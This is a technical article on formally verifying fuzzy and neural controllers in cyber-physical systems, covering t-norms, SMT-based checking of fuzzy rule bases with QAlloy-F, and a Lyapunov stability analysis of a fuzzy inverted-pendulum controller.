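# Formal verification of neural controllers in cyber-physical systems, compared with fuzzy controllers

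## Fuzzy controllers, neural controllers and what it means to verify them

A cyber-physical system, such as an aircraft, a robot or a self-driving car, combines a physical process with the software that senses and steers it. Formally verifying such a system means using a mathematical model to prove that it meets a stated requirement in every case the model covers. Much of the difficulty lies in the controller, the part of the software that decides what to do next. A fuzzy controller computes its output from if-then rules whose conditions hold to a degree between 0 and 1, while a neural controller uses a trained neural network.

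Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, shows how a controller interacts with a physical process. A radar measures the gap and how fast it is closing. The controller uses these measurements to command the brakes or the engine, the car slows down or speeds up, and a moment later the radar measures the new gap. Control engineers call the physical process (here the car, the road and the vehicle in front) the plant. The controller works in separate steps while the plant changes continuously. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) therefore models these systems as hybrid systems, which combine program steps with differential equations.

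### Fuzzy inference

Fuzzy control began with processes that skilled operators could run but nobody could model well. The idea was to write down an operator's rules of thumb and have a machine apply them. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) lists some of the field's milestones, including Zadeh's papers of 1972 and 1973, a steam engine that Mamdani and Assilian controlled in 1974, and Østergaard's work on cement kilns a few years later.

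The computation starts with membership functions. A membership function gives the degree to which a measured value fits a word. In Lee's example of car speeds, "slow" means below about 40 miles per hour, "moderate" close to 55 and "fast" above about 70, and a speed in between can fit two words partly. For the cruise controller, suppose that "short" has degree 1 for any gap up to 10 metres and falls in a straight line to 0 at 50 metres. Suppose also that "closing fast" rises from 0 at 2 metres per second to 1 at 12. A gap of 22 metres that is closing at 8 metres per second is then short to degree 0.7 and closing fast to degree 0.6. This step is fuzzification. Two rules will do for illustration:

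- IF the gap is short AND it is closing fast THEN brake hard.
- IF the gap is long THEN brake gently.

To apply the "and" in the first rule, a t-norm (short for triangular norm) combines the degrees 0.7 and 0.6 into a single number, the strength of the rule. *Alloy Goes Fuzzy*, by Silva, Cunha and colleagues, gives the conditions a t-norm must meet. The order and grouping of the degrees must not affect the result, raising a degree must never lower the result, and combining any degree x with 1 must give x. Every t-norm therefore agrees with ordinary logic when each degree is 0 or 1, but different t-norms can give different results for degrees in between.

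The next step depends on the type of rule. In a Mamdani controller, the output of a rule is another fuzzy word, so "hard" has its own membership function over braking levels. The controller often cuts that function off at the rule's strength. Aggregation then merges the clipped shapes of all the rules into one, often by taking the highest value at each point. Defuzzification picks a single number from the merged shape, such as its centre of gravity or the point where it is highest.

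In a Takagi-Sugeno controller the output of each rule is a formula in the measured values, and there are no shapes to merge. Kober and Babuška (2018), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides from Delft, give the output as an average of the formulas, weighted by how strongly each rule applies. For K rules with strengths w₁ to w_K and formulas aᵢx + bᵢ, it is

y = [w₁(a₁x + b₁) + … + w_K(a_K x + b_K)] / (w₁ + … + w_K).

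Silva and colleagues regard Mamdani rules as better suited to human use and Takagi-Sugeno rules as cheaper to compute. The simplest formula is a constant. Let "hard" be a deceleration of 6 m/s² and "gently" 1 m/s², and let the gap be long to degree 0.3, which is 1 minus the degree to which it is short. The choice of t-norm then changes the command:

| T-norm | Formula | 0.7 "and" 0.6 | Resulting deceleration |
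|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(x, y) | 0.6 | 4.3 m/s² |
| Product | x · y | 0.42 | 3.9 m/s² |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 | 3.5 m/s² |

A proof about a fuzzy controller therefore holds only for the t-norm it assumes. Kober and Babuška stress that a fuzzy controller is a completely deterministic nonlinear mapping, so the same measurements always give the same command. Rule bases can be large. With four inputs and five words for each, a full rule base has 5⁴ = 625 rules, which Kober and Babuška reduce to 75 by arranging three smaller rule bases in a hierarchy.

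### Neural controllers

A feedforward neural network is also a fixed mapping from measurements to a command, but its intermediate calculations have no verbal labels. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write layer i as zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values zᵢ₋₁ using the weights Wᵢ, adds the constants bᵢ and applies an activation function σᵢ. Their survey deals mostly with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which sets negative values to zero and leaves others unchanged.

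A toy network for the cruise controller could have two such units. With d for the gap in metres and v for the closing speed in metres per second, let

z₁ = max(0, 0.5v − 0.1d + 1),
z₂ = max(0, 0.1d − 0.5v − 1),
braking = 1.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ + 0.1.

At d = 22 and v = 8, the first unit gives 2.8, the second gives 0, and the network brakes at 4.3 m/s², about the same as the fuzzy controller with the minimum. A negative result would mean acceleration. A ReLU network is piecewise linear because each unit outputs either zero or its unchanged sum. Its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along folds.

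A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights of a real neural controller. In imitation learning, the program adjusts them until the network's outputs match the recorded actions of a human driver or an existing controller. In reinforcement learning, the network controls the system, usually in simulation. A reward function scores what happens, and the program changes the weights to raise the score. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, write that reinforcement learning is appealing when the desired behaviour is hard to program but easy to reward. They add that optimising a reward gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, list autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems as areas where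 neural controllers are used.

Being learned and being a neural network are separate properties of a controller. Fuzzy controllers can be learned too. Kober and Babuška show how to fit the constants in the rules to data by least squares, and how to extract membership functions by clustering. Kresse and colleagues train differentiable weightless controllers by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, but the finished controller is an exact Boolean circuit, built mainly from small lookup tables, that runs without any floating-point multiplication. A person can also write part of a neural network by hand. For example, the Łukasiewicz t-norm in the table, max(0, x + y − 1), is a ReLU unit with weights 1 and 1 and constant −1.

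How hard a controller is to verify depends on the function it computes, whether an expert chose its parameters or an algorithm learned them. But an expert can explain what a rule they wrote is for, while a rule fitted to data may have no such explanation, even though it still reads as a sentence.

### Safety, stability and the loop

A safety requirement excludes certain states, such as a gap of zero. Platzer writes such requirements as P → [α]Q, which means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after every run of the system α. For the cruise controller, P might limit the initial gap and closing speed, and Q would be the condition that the gap is positive. A stability requirement concerns where the system settles. After a disturbance, the car should return to its intended distance and stay near it. Proofs of stability commonly use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that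 decreases along every run. Neither requirement implies the other. A car whose gap swings between 10 and 60 metres forever is safe but never settles, and a stable controller may still let the car hit the one in front before the gap settles.

Safety and stability in this sense are closed-loop properties, since they concern the controller and the plant running together. Li and colleagues write the plant as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where x is the state and u the command. They then substitute the controller's output π(xₜ) for uₜ, which gives xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)), a single map from each state to the next. An open-loop property concerns only the controller. Liu and colleagues define it as a requirement that the output lie in a given set whenever the input lies in another. For example, the controller must brake at 3 m/s² or more whenever the gap is under 22 m and closing at over 8 m/s.

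Open-loop properties are easier to prove than closed-loop ones but guarantee less. Suppose a car is 22 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 20 metres per second, and a solver has proved that its controller always applies the full 6 m/s² of braking in such a situation. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, full braking needs a gap of 20²/(2 · 6), or about 33 metres, so the car crashes even though the proved property holds. Kresse and colleagues argue that the action that caused a collision may come many steps before it, so safety requires reasoning about the whole loop over time. Research has nonetheless divided into open-loop and closed-loop work. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) contrasts methods that treat a network in isolation with a separate body of work, mainly from the systems and control field, on closed loops that contain one.

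### From tests to proofs

Engineers find real faults by testing controllers on large numbers of inputs. But testing cannot establish a property for all inputs because, as Liu and colleagues point out, there are effectively infinitely many. On digital hardware the number is finite, but still too large to test exhaustively. Two 32-bit measurements have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need nearly 600 years to check a single step of the controller, without simulating the plant's response.

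To prove that a property holds for all inputs, one writes its negation as a formula and checks whether any values satisfy it. If none do, the property always holds. Any values that do satisfy it are a counterexample, a concrete case in which the controller violates the property.

The toy network is small enough to do this by hand. Take the requirement that it brakes at 3 m/s² or more for every gap from 10 to 22 m and every closing speed from 8 to 12 m/s. The negation is that some gap and speed in those ranges give braking below 3 m/s². In those ranges 0.5v − 0.1d + 1 is never less than 2.8, so z₁ is at least 2.8 and z₂ is always 0. Braking is therefore at least 4.3 m/s², so the negation has no solution and the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many pairs. If the speed range starts at 4 m/s instead of 8, d = 22 with v = 4 is a counterexample, because the network then brakes at only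 1.3 m/s².

For anything larger, a program has to do the search. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett and Tinelli (2018) define the problem of that name (SMT) as deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable with respect to some theory, such as the theory of arithmetic. An SMT solver is a program for this problem. An article in *Communications of the ACM*, also called *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, shows how the parts of a solver work together on the formula "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5". The solver first replaces "a is at least 3" with p and "a is at least 5" with q, which leaves "not p, and p or q". A search over true and false finds that p false and q true would work. A second component, which handles arithmetic, rejects this answer because no number is below 3 and at least 5. It returns a new clause, "p or not q", that excludes the answer. The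 search runs again with this clause and finds nothing, so the original formula has no solution. In a formula for a controller, the true-or-false choices would include whether a gap lies on the sloping part of a membership function, or whether a ReLU outputs zero.

Tools for neural networks follow the same convention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition in which each specification describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the description is unsatisfiable. A tool may also answer "unknown". A *sound* method never declares a false property proved. A *complete* method, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The competition penalises unsoundness more heavily than incompleteness: a correct answer earns 10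 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Liu and colleagues call a false counterexample a failure of completeness, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls it a failure of soundness.

Many sound methods give up completeness for speed. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If the whole set meets the requirement, so does the controller. If part of the set violates it, the result is inconclusive, because the controller may never produce those outputs. Kresse and colleagues note that in closed loops, too, a controller that fails certification is not necessarily unsafe. Some incompleteness is unavoidable there, because computing exactly which states a sufficiently general hybrid system can reach is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm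 can do it in every case.

The strategy for verifying a fuzzy controller is to write the membership functions, the rules and the t-norm as one logical formula with numbers in it, add the negated requirement, and have a solver look for a violation. This procedure doesn't depend on the words "short" and "fast", and the same reasoning worked for the toy network, which has no such words. But a trained network may contain far more arithmetic than a rule base, and it has no terms for stating what any part of it is supposed to do. The question is which steps of the fuzzy strategy still work for a neural controller: writing the formula, solving it, adding the plant and interpreting the answer.

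## Checking a fuzzy rule base as a logical model with degrees of truth

QAlloy-F, which Silva and colleagues presented in 2024, applies this strategy to fuzzy rule bases. It extends Alloy, a language in which a designer describes a system as sets of objects and relations between them. Alloy's "run" command searches for an example that fits the description, and its "check" command searches for a counterexample to a property. Silva and colleagues intend the tool for early design, when an engineer is still comparing sets of rules.

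### Relations that hold to a degree

In standard Alloy a relation either holds between two objects or does not. In QAlloy-F it can hold to any degree from 0 to 1. One of the example models concerns medical diagnosis. A relation Q links patients to symptoms, and a relation R, which experts supply, links symptoms to diseases (cough to malaria with degree 0.7, for instance). Composing the two gives a degree for each patient p and disease d:

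(Q · R)(p, d) = ⊔ₛ ( Q(p, s) ⊓ R(s, d) )

Here s runs over the symptoms, ⊓ is the t-norm, and ⊔ is the matching t-conorm, which represents "or". The user chooses one of five t-norms, and this choice determines the t-conorm. The minimum is paired with the maximum, the Łukasiewicz t-norm with min(1, x + y), and the product with x + y − xy.

A model has finitely many objects, so a relation is a matrix of degrees. QAlloy-F turns each unknown entry into a real-valued variable. Composition becomes a matrix product in which ⊓ replaces multiplication and ⊔ replaces addition. The resulting formula is in quantifier-free nonlinear real arithmetic, so it can contain sums, products and comparisons of unknown real numbers but no "for all" or "there exists". One of four SMT solvers (Z3, MathSAT, CVC4 or Yices) then looks for a solution.

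Alloy limits the number of objects in a search, so a passed check usually covers only systems up to a certain size. This limit does not weaken the result for a fuzzy controller with a fixed list of words. A passed check still covers all real-valued measurements within their intervals.

### The automatic heater

The main example in Silva and colleagues' paper is a heater that reacts to temperature, from −20 to 50 °C, and to relative humidity. Its output is a power level between 0 (off) and 1 (full heat). QAlloy-F has no separate type for measurements, so the model scales the temperature T to (T + 20)/70 and stores it as a degree. On this scale 15 °C becomes 0.5. Converted back to degrees Celsius, the membership functions for temperature are:

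- Cold has degree 1 up to −5 °C and falls to 0 at 10 °C.
- Warm rises from 0 at 5 °C to 1 at 20 °C, stays there until 30 °C and falls to 0 at 40 °C.
- Hot rises from 0 at 30 °C to 1 at 40 °C.

Humidity can be dry, normal or wet, and power can be low, mid or high. Four rules connect them:

| | Dry | Normal | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold** | mid | no rule | high |
| **Warm** | no rule | low | no rule |
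| **Hot** | low | no rule | no rule |

The model stores these rules as a relation between three words, so that "cold, wet, high" is one entry. Composing the relation with the degrees of the temperature words, and then with those of the humidity words, gives a degree for each power word. For example, "high" gets the degree cold ⊓ wet. The power level must fit the power word with the highest degree, at least to that degree. When no rule applies, the power is 0.5. Silva and colleagues take this default from MATLAB, the engineering software in which they first designed the heater. They also supply a prototype that translates MATLAB's files into QAlloy-F models.

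This version of defuzzification allows every power level at which the winning word's clipped shape is highest, rather than computing a single number. A proof therefore covers a controller that picks the lowest, middle or highest of those levels, but in general not one that uses the centre of gravity.

The designer can first explore the model with a "run" command. Searching for a temperature above 0.8 (36 °C) with power below 0.1 returns a case with very dry air, as expected from the rule for hot and dry air. The designer can then use a "check" command to test the requirement that power is at most 0.5 whenever the temperature is above 0.5 (15 °C). QAlloy-F finds no counterexample.

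Above 15 °C the degree of "cold" is 0. Any t-norm gives 0 when one of its arguments is 0, because combining 0 with 1 gives 0 and lowering the 1 cannot raise the result. The two rules for cold air therefore have no effect, and the other two can only output low power. Any power level that is low to a positive degree must be at most 0.5, because otherwise the solver would have found a violation. If neither of the other two rules applies, the power is exactly 0.5.

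QAlloy-F can also check unfinished rule bases. Silva and colleagues repeat the check but require only that the rule base contain the four rules. With three words for each variable, there are 27 possible rules, so the solver may add any combination of the other 23. One query therefore covers more than 8 million rule bases, each with all its temperatures and humidities. The solver finds a counterexample in which, with the extra rule "warm and dry gives mid", a low humidity raises the power past the limit.

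The violation may be tiny. Warm, dry air had no rule before, so the heater ran at exactly 0.5. The new rule sets the heater to "mid", which includes some levels above 0.5, and the requirement does not distinguish 0.51 from 1. If the mid band is symmetrical around 0.5, a controller that takes the middle of the allowed levels will output 0.5. The counterexample would then arise because the model leaves the defuzzification method open, and the real controller would never produce it.

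To find a better rule, Silva and colleagues fix the temperature at 15 °C and the humidity at zero, then search for a larger rule base that gives a power below 0.5. QAlloy-F returns the rule "warm and dry gives low". The search covers only this one case, so it doesn't prove that the rule works in others. But the earlier argument still applies. Above 15 °C, only rules for low power can be active in the enlarged rule base, so it also meets the original requirement.

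### Combinations that no rule covers

Five of the nine cells in the rule table are empty. For example, air at 45 °C that is wet and not at all dry is hot to degree 1 and neither warm nor cold, but the only rule for hot air applies only if the air is also dry. No rule applies, so the heater runs at its default of half power. The check still passes because it allows a power of up to and including 0.5.

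Silva and colleagues describe the check as testing whether the heater can ever run on high power at moderate or hot temperatures. The proof answers that question correctly, but the formula allows a heater that few people would want. Replacing "at most 0.5" with "below 0.5" would expose the problem, as would a separate requirement that the power be low above 40 °C.

A designer could also make the requirement itself a matter of degree. *Fuzzy Requirements Verification in SysML v2* (Khelifati, Boukala-Ioualalen and Hammad, 2025) uses trapezoidal membership functions to compute how far a cyber-physical system satisfies vague requirements such as comfort. Such a degree would help here only if someone had thought to check the case of hot, wet air.

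Checking coverage directly is safer. Coverage means that at least one rule applies with positive strength for every temperature and humidity, and its negation is that some input gives every rule a strength of 0. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) proposes coverage as one of four proof obligations for a fuzzy model of aircraft-engine wear with 13 inputs and 333 rules. The others include bounds on the outputs and monotonicity, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as damage grows. The model's membership functions are piecewise linear and its rules output constants, so a solver could take the model without approximation. The paper presents these properties as candidates for proof, with conditions. For example, the bounds hold only if the membership degrees always add up to 1 and the rules' constants lie in the permitted range.

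At 5 °C the air is cold to degree 1/3 and neither warm nor hot, so the degrees of the heater's temperature words do not add up to 1. Whether the rules cover an input can therefore depend on the t-norm. Suppose the air at 5 °C is wet to degree 0.6 and not dry. With the minimum, the rule for cold and wet air has strength 1/3, and its output is high power. With the Łukasiewicz t-norm, the same rule has strength max(0, 1/3 + 0.6 − 1) = 0, so the heater falls back to half power even though the table has a rule for this case.

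Other methods look for gaps without doing arithmetic on the measurements. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) checks rules for ethical decisions about risk. It splits six rules into 12 simpler ones and converts them into a Petri net, a graph in which conditions enable transitions that produce conclusions. It then builds a second graph of the situations the net can reach and inspects it for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. A structural method like this is suited to finding the empty cells in the heater's table, but finding the gap at 5 °C requires calculating with the membership functions and the t-norm.

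### When the t-norm changes the verdict

The heater passes its 15-degree check with the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz t-norm, because the proof uses only a property that all t-norms share. For the diagnosis model, Silva and colleagues check whether a patient for whom chest pain is among the strongest symptoms always has "chest problem" among the leading diagnoses. This is true with the minimum but false with the other two t-norms.

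One can work out a counterexample by hand from the experts' table. Chest pain points to a chest problem with degree 0.8 and to malaria with 0.1. Temperature points to malaria with 0.7 and to a chest problem with 0.1, while cough points to malaria with 0.7 and to a chest problem with 0.2. Take a patient who has all three symptoms to degree 0.9 and no others:

| T-norm | T-conorm | Malaria | Chest problem |
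|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, x + y) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Product | x + y − xy | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The difference comes mainly from how "or" is computed. The maximum keeps only the strongest link between the symptoms and a disease. No link in the experts' table is stronger than the 0.8 between chest pain and a chest problem, so when chest pain is a leading symptom, no other disease can score higher. The other t-conorms let weaker evidence accumulate, so fever and cough together outweigh chest pain. In a variant of the model that also records the degree to which each patient does *not* have a symptom, the property fails even with the minimum.

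The solver reached both verdicts correctly. The three versions share a table but are different diagnostic rules, so each needs its own proof.

### How well the solvers cope

Silva and colleagues tested QAlloy-F on five models: the diagnosis model, its variant with negative evidence, the heater, a grouping of portraits by visual similarity, and a Takagi-Sugeno controller that sets a restaurant tip from the quality of the service and the food. They used three t-norms (minimum, Łukasiewicz and product) with all four solvers, on an ordinary eight-core computer with a limit of 10 minutes per command. They report that every command finished within a few seconds for at least one combination of solver and t-norm. For each t-norm, at least one solver settled each of the two heater checks in under six seconds.

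No solver was always the best, though Z3 and MathSAT were the most consistent. The choice of t-norm had a clearer effect. The published excerpt of the results covers ten commands, or 40 runs for each t-norm. With the product t-norm, 21 runs hit the time limit, compared with 4 for the minimum and 5 for the Łukasiewicz t-norm. In the tipping model, proving one property took about 2 seconds with the Łukasiewicz t-norm and at least 52 seconds with the product. For another command with the product, two solvers ran out of time and two returned "unknown", so none reached a verdict.

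The minimum and the Łukasiewicz t-norm are piecewise linear, so a solver can split them into cases, such as "x is smaller than y" and "y is smaller than x", that contain only sums and comparisons. The product t-norm multiplies one unknown degree by another, and no finite number of cases can reduce this to linear arithmetic. The weighted average in a Takagi-Sugeno controller also multiplies unknowns, whatever the t-norm, which may partly explain why the tipping model was slower than the heater model.

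*Solving Fuzzy Satisfiability via Mixed-Integer Non-Linear Programming* (Castro, 2026) instead presents SATFuL, a tool that translates formulas of fuzzy logic into optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, then solves them with optimisation software. An unknown restricted to 0 or 1 records which case of an operator applies. On 200 random sets of formulas in Łukasiewicz logic, SATFuL took 0.11 seconds on average and the established tool fuzzyDL took 3.74, and the two agreed on every answer. However, these formulas concern abstract degrees of truth and do not include the membership functions and defuzzification of a controller. Product logic is difficult for SATFuL too, because its negation and implication introduce quadratic constraints that are typically hard for optimisers to solve.

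Castro also describes how MNiBLoS, an earlier solver for product logic, can report a solution where none exists. His example is a formula of the form "not A implies x", where "not A" can only be 0 or 1 and x is at most 0.5. The formula's value is then either 1 or x, so it can never be 0.75, yet MNiBLoS may classify the constraint that it equals 0.75 as satisfiable. In verification, where the formula is the negated requirement, such an error causes a false alarm.

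The opposite error, in which the tool reports a false property as proved, is worse. Castro notes that optimisers such as Gurobi and SCIP compute with finite precision and may fail to find certain solutions. The error occurs if a missed solution is a counterexample. Solvers with exact arithmetic, such as Yices, avoid this, which is a good reason to accept longer running times when the result must count as a proof.

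### More useful counterexamples, and what the model omits

A single counterexample seldom tells a designer what is wrong with a rule base, so Alloy lets the user ask for another. This works badly with real numbers, because after excluding a patient with a cough of degree 0.70, the solver can return one with 0.7001, and so on forever. *On Quantitative Solution Iteration in QAlloy*, a 2025 follow-up by Silva, Macedo and Oliveira, splits the request into two operations. "Next Structure" changes which relations hold at all, which in the unfinished heater model could mean a different extra rule. "Next Quantity" keeps the structure and changes the numbers. To choose the new numbers, the tool uses a solver that can also maximise, and looks for a solution far from all the earlier ones. If it measured distance only from the last solution, it would jump back and forth between two groups of near-copies.

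They tried the new commands on 19 queries, including some about the heater and the tipping controller, and always used the minimum as the t-norm in the fuzzy models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average distance between the first ten solutions rose from 11 with plain enumeration to 76 with one of the best settings for quantities. That setting ran out of time on 2 queries. They have not yet tested whether designers find the more varied examples more helpful.

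The heater model supports only defuzzification by the maximum, and it uses the chosen t-norm and its t-conorm both to combine conditions and to merge rules, whereas MATLAB allows other settings. As written, the model can also cause a check to silently skip some inputs. If two power words tie for the highest degree, the power must fit both, and if no power level does, the model has no solution for that input. For example, at 7.5 °C the air is cold and warm to degree 1/6 each, so with the minimum as the t-norm, "high" and "low" can tie if the air is also wet and normal to a high enough degree. The 15-degree check is unaffected because only "low" can have the highest degree above 15 °C.

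The proof also applies to a description of the controller, not to the program that runs in the heater. The translator helps keep the description consistent with the program because it starts from the designer's own file. But the model rounds the corners of the membership functions to three decimals and computes with exact real numbers, and the controller's code may do neither.

Finally, the model does not include the room, so the 15-degree check proves only an open-loop property and cannot show whether the room ever reaches 20 °C or overshoots it. Alloy 6, the current version of the language, can describe sequences of states. Silva, Macedo and Oliveira were moving QAlloy to Alloy 6 in 2025 but had not yet added support for its temporal features.

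## Checking a fuzzy controller together with its plant

To prove something about a closed loop, the formula needs the plant's equations as well as the controller's rules. Arnett, Cook and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, tried this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that balances upright on a pivot and falls unless a torque at the pivot keeps correcting it. Their rod is 1 metre long and has a mass of 1 kilogram. Its angle θ from the vertical obeys

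θ̈ = 3(T + 4.905 sin θ).

Each dot stands for a rate of change, T is the torque in newton metres, and the sine term is the toppling effect of gravity. The controller's inputs are the error e = −θ and the error rate ė = −θ̇. Each input is described with seven words, from "negative big" to "positive big", so a full table has 49 rules. Arnett and colleagues tuned the controller using expert knowledge and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best candidates, so the controller was partly learned. In simulation, it corrected the rod faster than a conventional linear controller.

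### From 49 rules to 36 polynomials

Arnett and colleagues restrict the design so that the controller is a simple formula. Every membership function is a triangle that ends where its neighbours peak, so at most two words apply to any measurement and their degrees add up to 1. They use the product as the t-norm. The torque is the average of the centre points of the rules' output words, weighted by the rules' strengths.

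The peaks divide the plane of errors and error rates into 6 × 6 = 36 rectangular cells. Take one cell, in which e lies between neighbouring peaks a and a + w, and ė between b and b + h. Let

s = (e − a)/w and t = (ė − b)/h.

The upper of the two error words then has degree s and the lower one 1 − s. The error-rate words have degrees t and 1 − t. Four rules apply, one for each corner of the cell. Write U₀₀, U₁₀, U₀₁ and U₁₁ for their outputs, where the first index is 1 for the upper error word and the second is 1 for the upper error-rate word. The four strengths add up to 1, so the weighted average needs no division:

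T = (1 − s)(1 − t)U₀₀ + s(1 − t)U₁₀ + (1 − s)tU₀₁ + stU₁₁.

Multiplying this out leaves a constant, a multiple of s, a multiple of t and a multiple of st. Since s is linear in e and t is linear in ė, the torque in the cell has the form

T = K₁e + K₂ė + K₁₂eė + K_c,

where, for example, K₁₂ = (U₁₁ − U₁₀ − U₀₁ + U₀₀)/(wh). The coefficients change from cell to cell, but the torque is continuous across the borders.

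In the cell where both inputs lie between "zero" and "positive small", the rule table gives zero torque at one corner, "positive small" at two and "positive medium" at the fourth. In this example, which uses made-up values on a normalised scale, the input set "positive small" peaks at 0.4 for the error e and 0.5 for the error rate ė, and the three output torques are 0, 0.3 and 0.5. With s = e/0.4 and t = ė/0.5, the torque is T = 0.3s + 0.3t − 0.1st = 0.75e + 0.6ė − 0.5eė.

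The product t-norm and the weighted average were hard for QAlloy-F's solvers, but here each cell contains only one product of unknowns and no division. The partition also rules out gaps like the heater's at 5 °C, because the rules' strengths always add up to 1 when the table is full. The conversion is exact if the controller obeys the restrictions. According to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, such an encoding also requires a finite rule base and a controller that keeps no memory between cycles.

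### A torque in the right direction

The first requirement is that when e and ė have the same sign, the torque has that sign too. The rod is then leaning one way and falling further that way, so the torque must oppose the fall. When the signs differ, the rod is already moving back and the right torque depends on its speed, so the requirement sets no condition. The SMT solver Z3 found no violation in any cell. Arnett and colleagues then deliberately added a bad rule that applied a large positive torque when the error and error rate were both large and negative, and Z3 identified the cell that contained it.

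The rule table is almost enough to prove this requirement. Within a cell, the torque is a weighted average of the four corner outputs, so it stays within their range. None of the 16 table entries for inputs from "zero" to "positive big" is negative. If the "zero" words peak exactly at 0, no cell mixes positive and negative inputs, so the torque cannot have the wrong sign.

This requirement is still an open-loop property because it doesn't involve the pendulum's equation. When the rod leans by 0.1 radians, gravity exerts a toppling torque of about 0.49 newton metres. A controller that always applied 0.1 newton metres in the right direction would meet the requirement, but the rod would still fall.

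### The Lyapunov test

The second requirement, stability, does involve the plant. As a candidate Lyapunov function, Arnett and colleagues chose

V = ½θ̇² + 243(1 − cos θ).

This is 0 when the rod is upright and at rest, and positive for every other state near that one. If V never increases along any run, a rod that starts close enough to upright stays close. Substituting the pendulum's equation into the derivative of V gives

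V̇ = 3θ̇(T + 85.905 sin θ).

The negated requirement is that some state has V̇ > 0. Arnett and colleagues gave Z3 this formula for each cell, replacing T with that cell's polynomial. Together the cells cover angles up to 0.1255 radians (about 7 degrees) and rates up to 1.628 radians per second in either direction. The queries don't need to model the rod's motion over time, because V̇ depends only on the present state.

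They found no violation when they evaluated V̇ at many separate points in MATLAB, but Z3 found violations in 8 of the 36 cells. The linear controller, which they tested with 334 in place of 243, also passed at the sampled points and failed in Z3. They then ran 5,000 simulations of the fuzzy controller from starting points inside the eight cells and saw no sign of instability.

These results do not conflict. V̇ > 0 means that this V is rising at that moment, which can happen while the rod is settling. A suitable V proves stability, but if one candidate fails, another might still succeed. In an earlier draft, Arnett and colleagues used a different function and found violations in only two cells. That draft required V̇ to be strictly negative, which is impossible at the upright resting state, where V̇ is always 0.

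The final version's candidate could not have succeeded either. If the bracket T + 85.905 sin θ is positive at some angle when the rod is still, it remains positive when the rod moves very slowly in the positive direction, which makes V̇ positive. If the bracket is negative, a slow movement in the negative direction has the same effect. The test can therefore pass only if the torque on a motionless rod equals −85.905 sin θ at every angle. But for a fixed error rate, the polynomial in each cell is a straight line in e, so it cannot match a sine curve over any interval. At least one cell must fail in each of the six intervals of the angle, which is consistent with the eight failures that Z3 found.

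Arnett and colleagues suggest letting the solver choose the coefficients in V = c₁(1 − cos θ) + ½c₂θ̇². They report that their first attempts were inconclusive and describe the amount of computation required as the main obstacle. But the same argument rules out every positive choice of c₁ and c₂, so more computation would not help for functions of this form.

A function that fits the controller works better. The linear controller applies T = −113θ − 7.6θ̇. For

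V = ½θ̇² + 169.5θ² − 14.715(1 − cos θ),

the sine terms cancel and V̇ = −22.8θ̇², which is never positive. V itself is positive away from the upright resting state, so the linear controller is stable even though it failed the solver's test.

The same construction carries over to the fuzzy controller. Write T(θ, θ̇) for its torque and let

V = ½θ̇² − 3∫₀^θ [T(φ, 0) + 4.905 sin φ] dφ.

Then V̇ = 3θ̇[T(θ, θ̇) − T(θ, 0)]. In the rule table, the output word never moves towards "negative big" as the error rate rises. If the output points lie in the order of their names, a positive θ̇ therefore never raises the torque above T(θ, 0) and a negative θ̇ never lowers it below T(θ, 0), so V̇ is never positive. V must also be positive, which holds if the torque on a leaning, motionless rod always opposes gravity and exceeds it. A solver can check this with the trained numbers, one angle interval at a time.

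The sampled points missed the violations because the affected region is narrow. For the linear controller, V rises only when the rod is drifting away from upright at less than about 0.05 radians per second. A grid with one row of points at rate 0 and the next above 0.05 has no points in that region.

Z3 also cannot handle the sine function, so Arnett and colleagues replaced sin θ with θ − θ³/6 + θ⁵/120. They give the largest error within the range as 9.72 × 10⁻¹¹, which changes V̇ by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The formula does not include this error, so, strictly speaking, the verdicts for the 28 cells that passed apply to a slightly different pendulum. One could account for the error by adding an unknown ε, constrained to lie between −10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰, to the polynomial. A proof would then cover every value of ε, including the true error at each angle.

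### Searching rounded states

Another approach does follow the loop through time. *A model checking technique for the verification of fuzzy control systems* (Intrigila, Magazzeni and colleagues, 2005) uses a modified version of Murphi, a model checker that explores a system's states one by one. The search begins with the permitted starting states and computes the state that follows each one. It stores every new state and continues until it reaches a forbidden state or finds no new ones. The path to a forbidden state is a counterexample.

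Such a search is guaranteed to end only if the number of states is finite, so the modified Murphi stores measurements as numbers of limited precision. With the pendulum's angle rounded to 0.001 radians and its rate to 0.01 radians per second, the range that Arnett and colleagues examined contains about 82,000 states. Adding one decimal place to each raises this to about 8 million.

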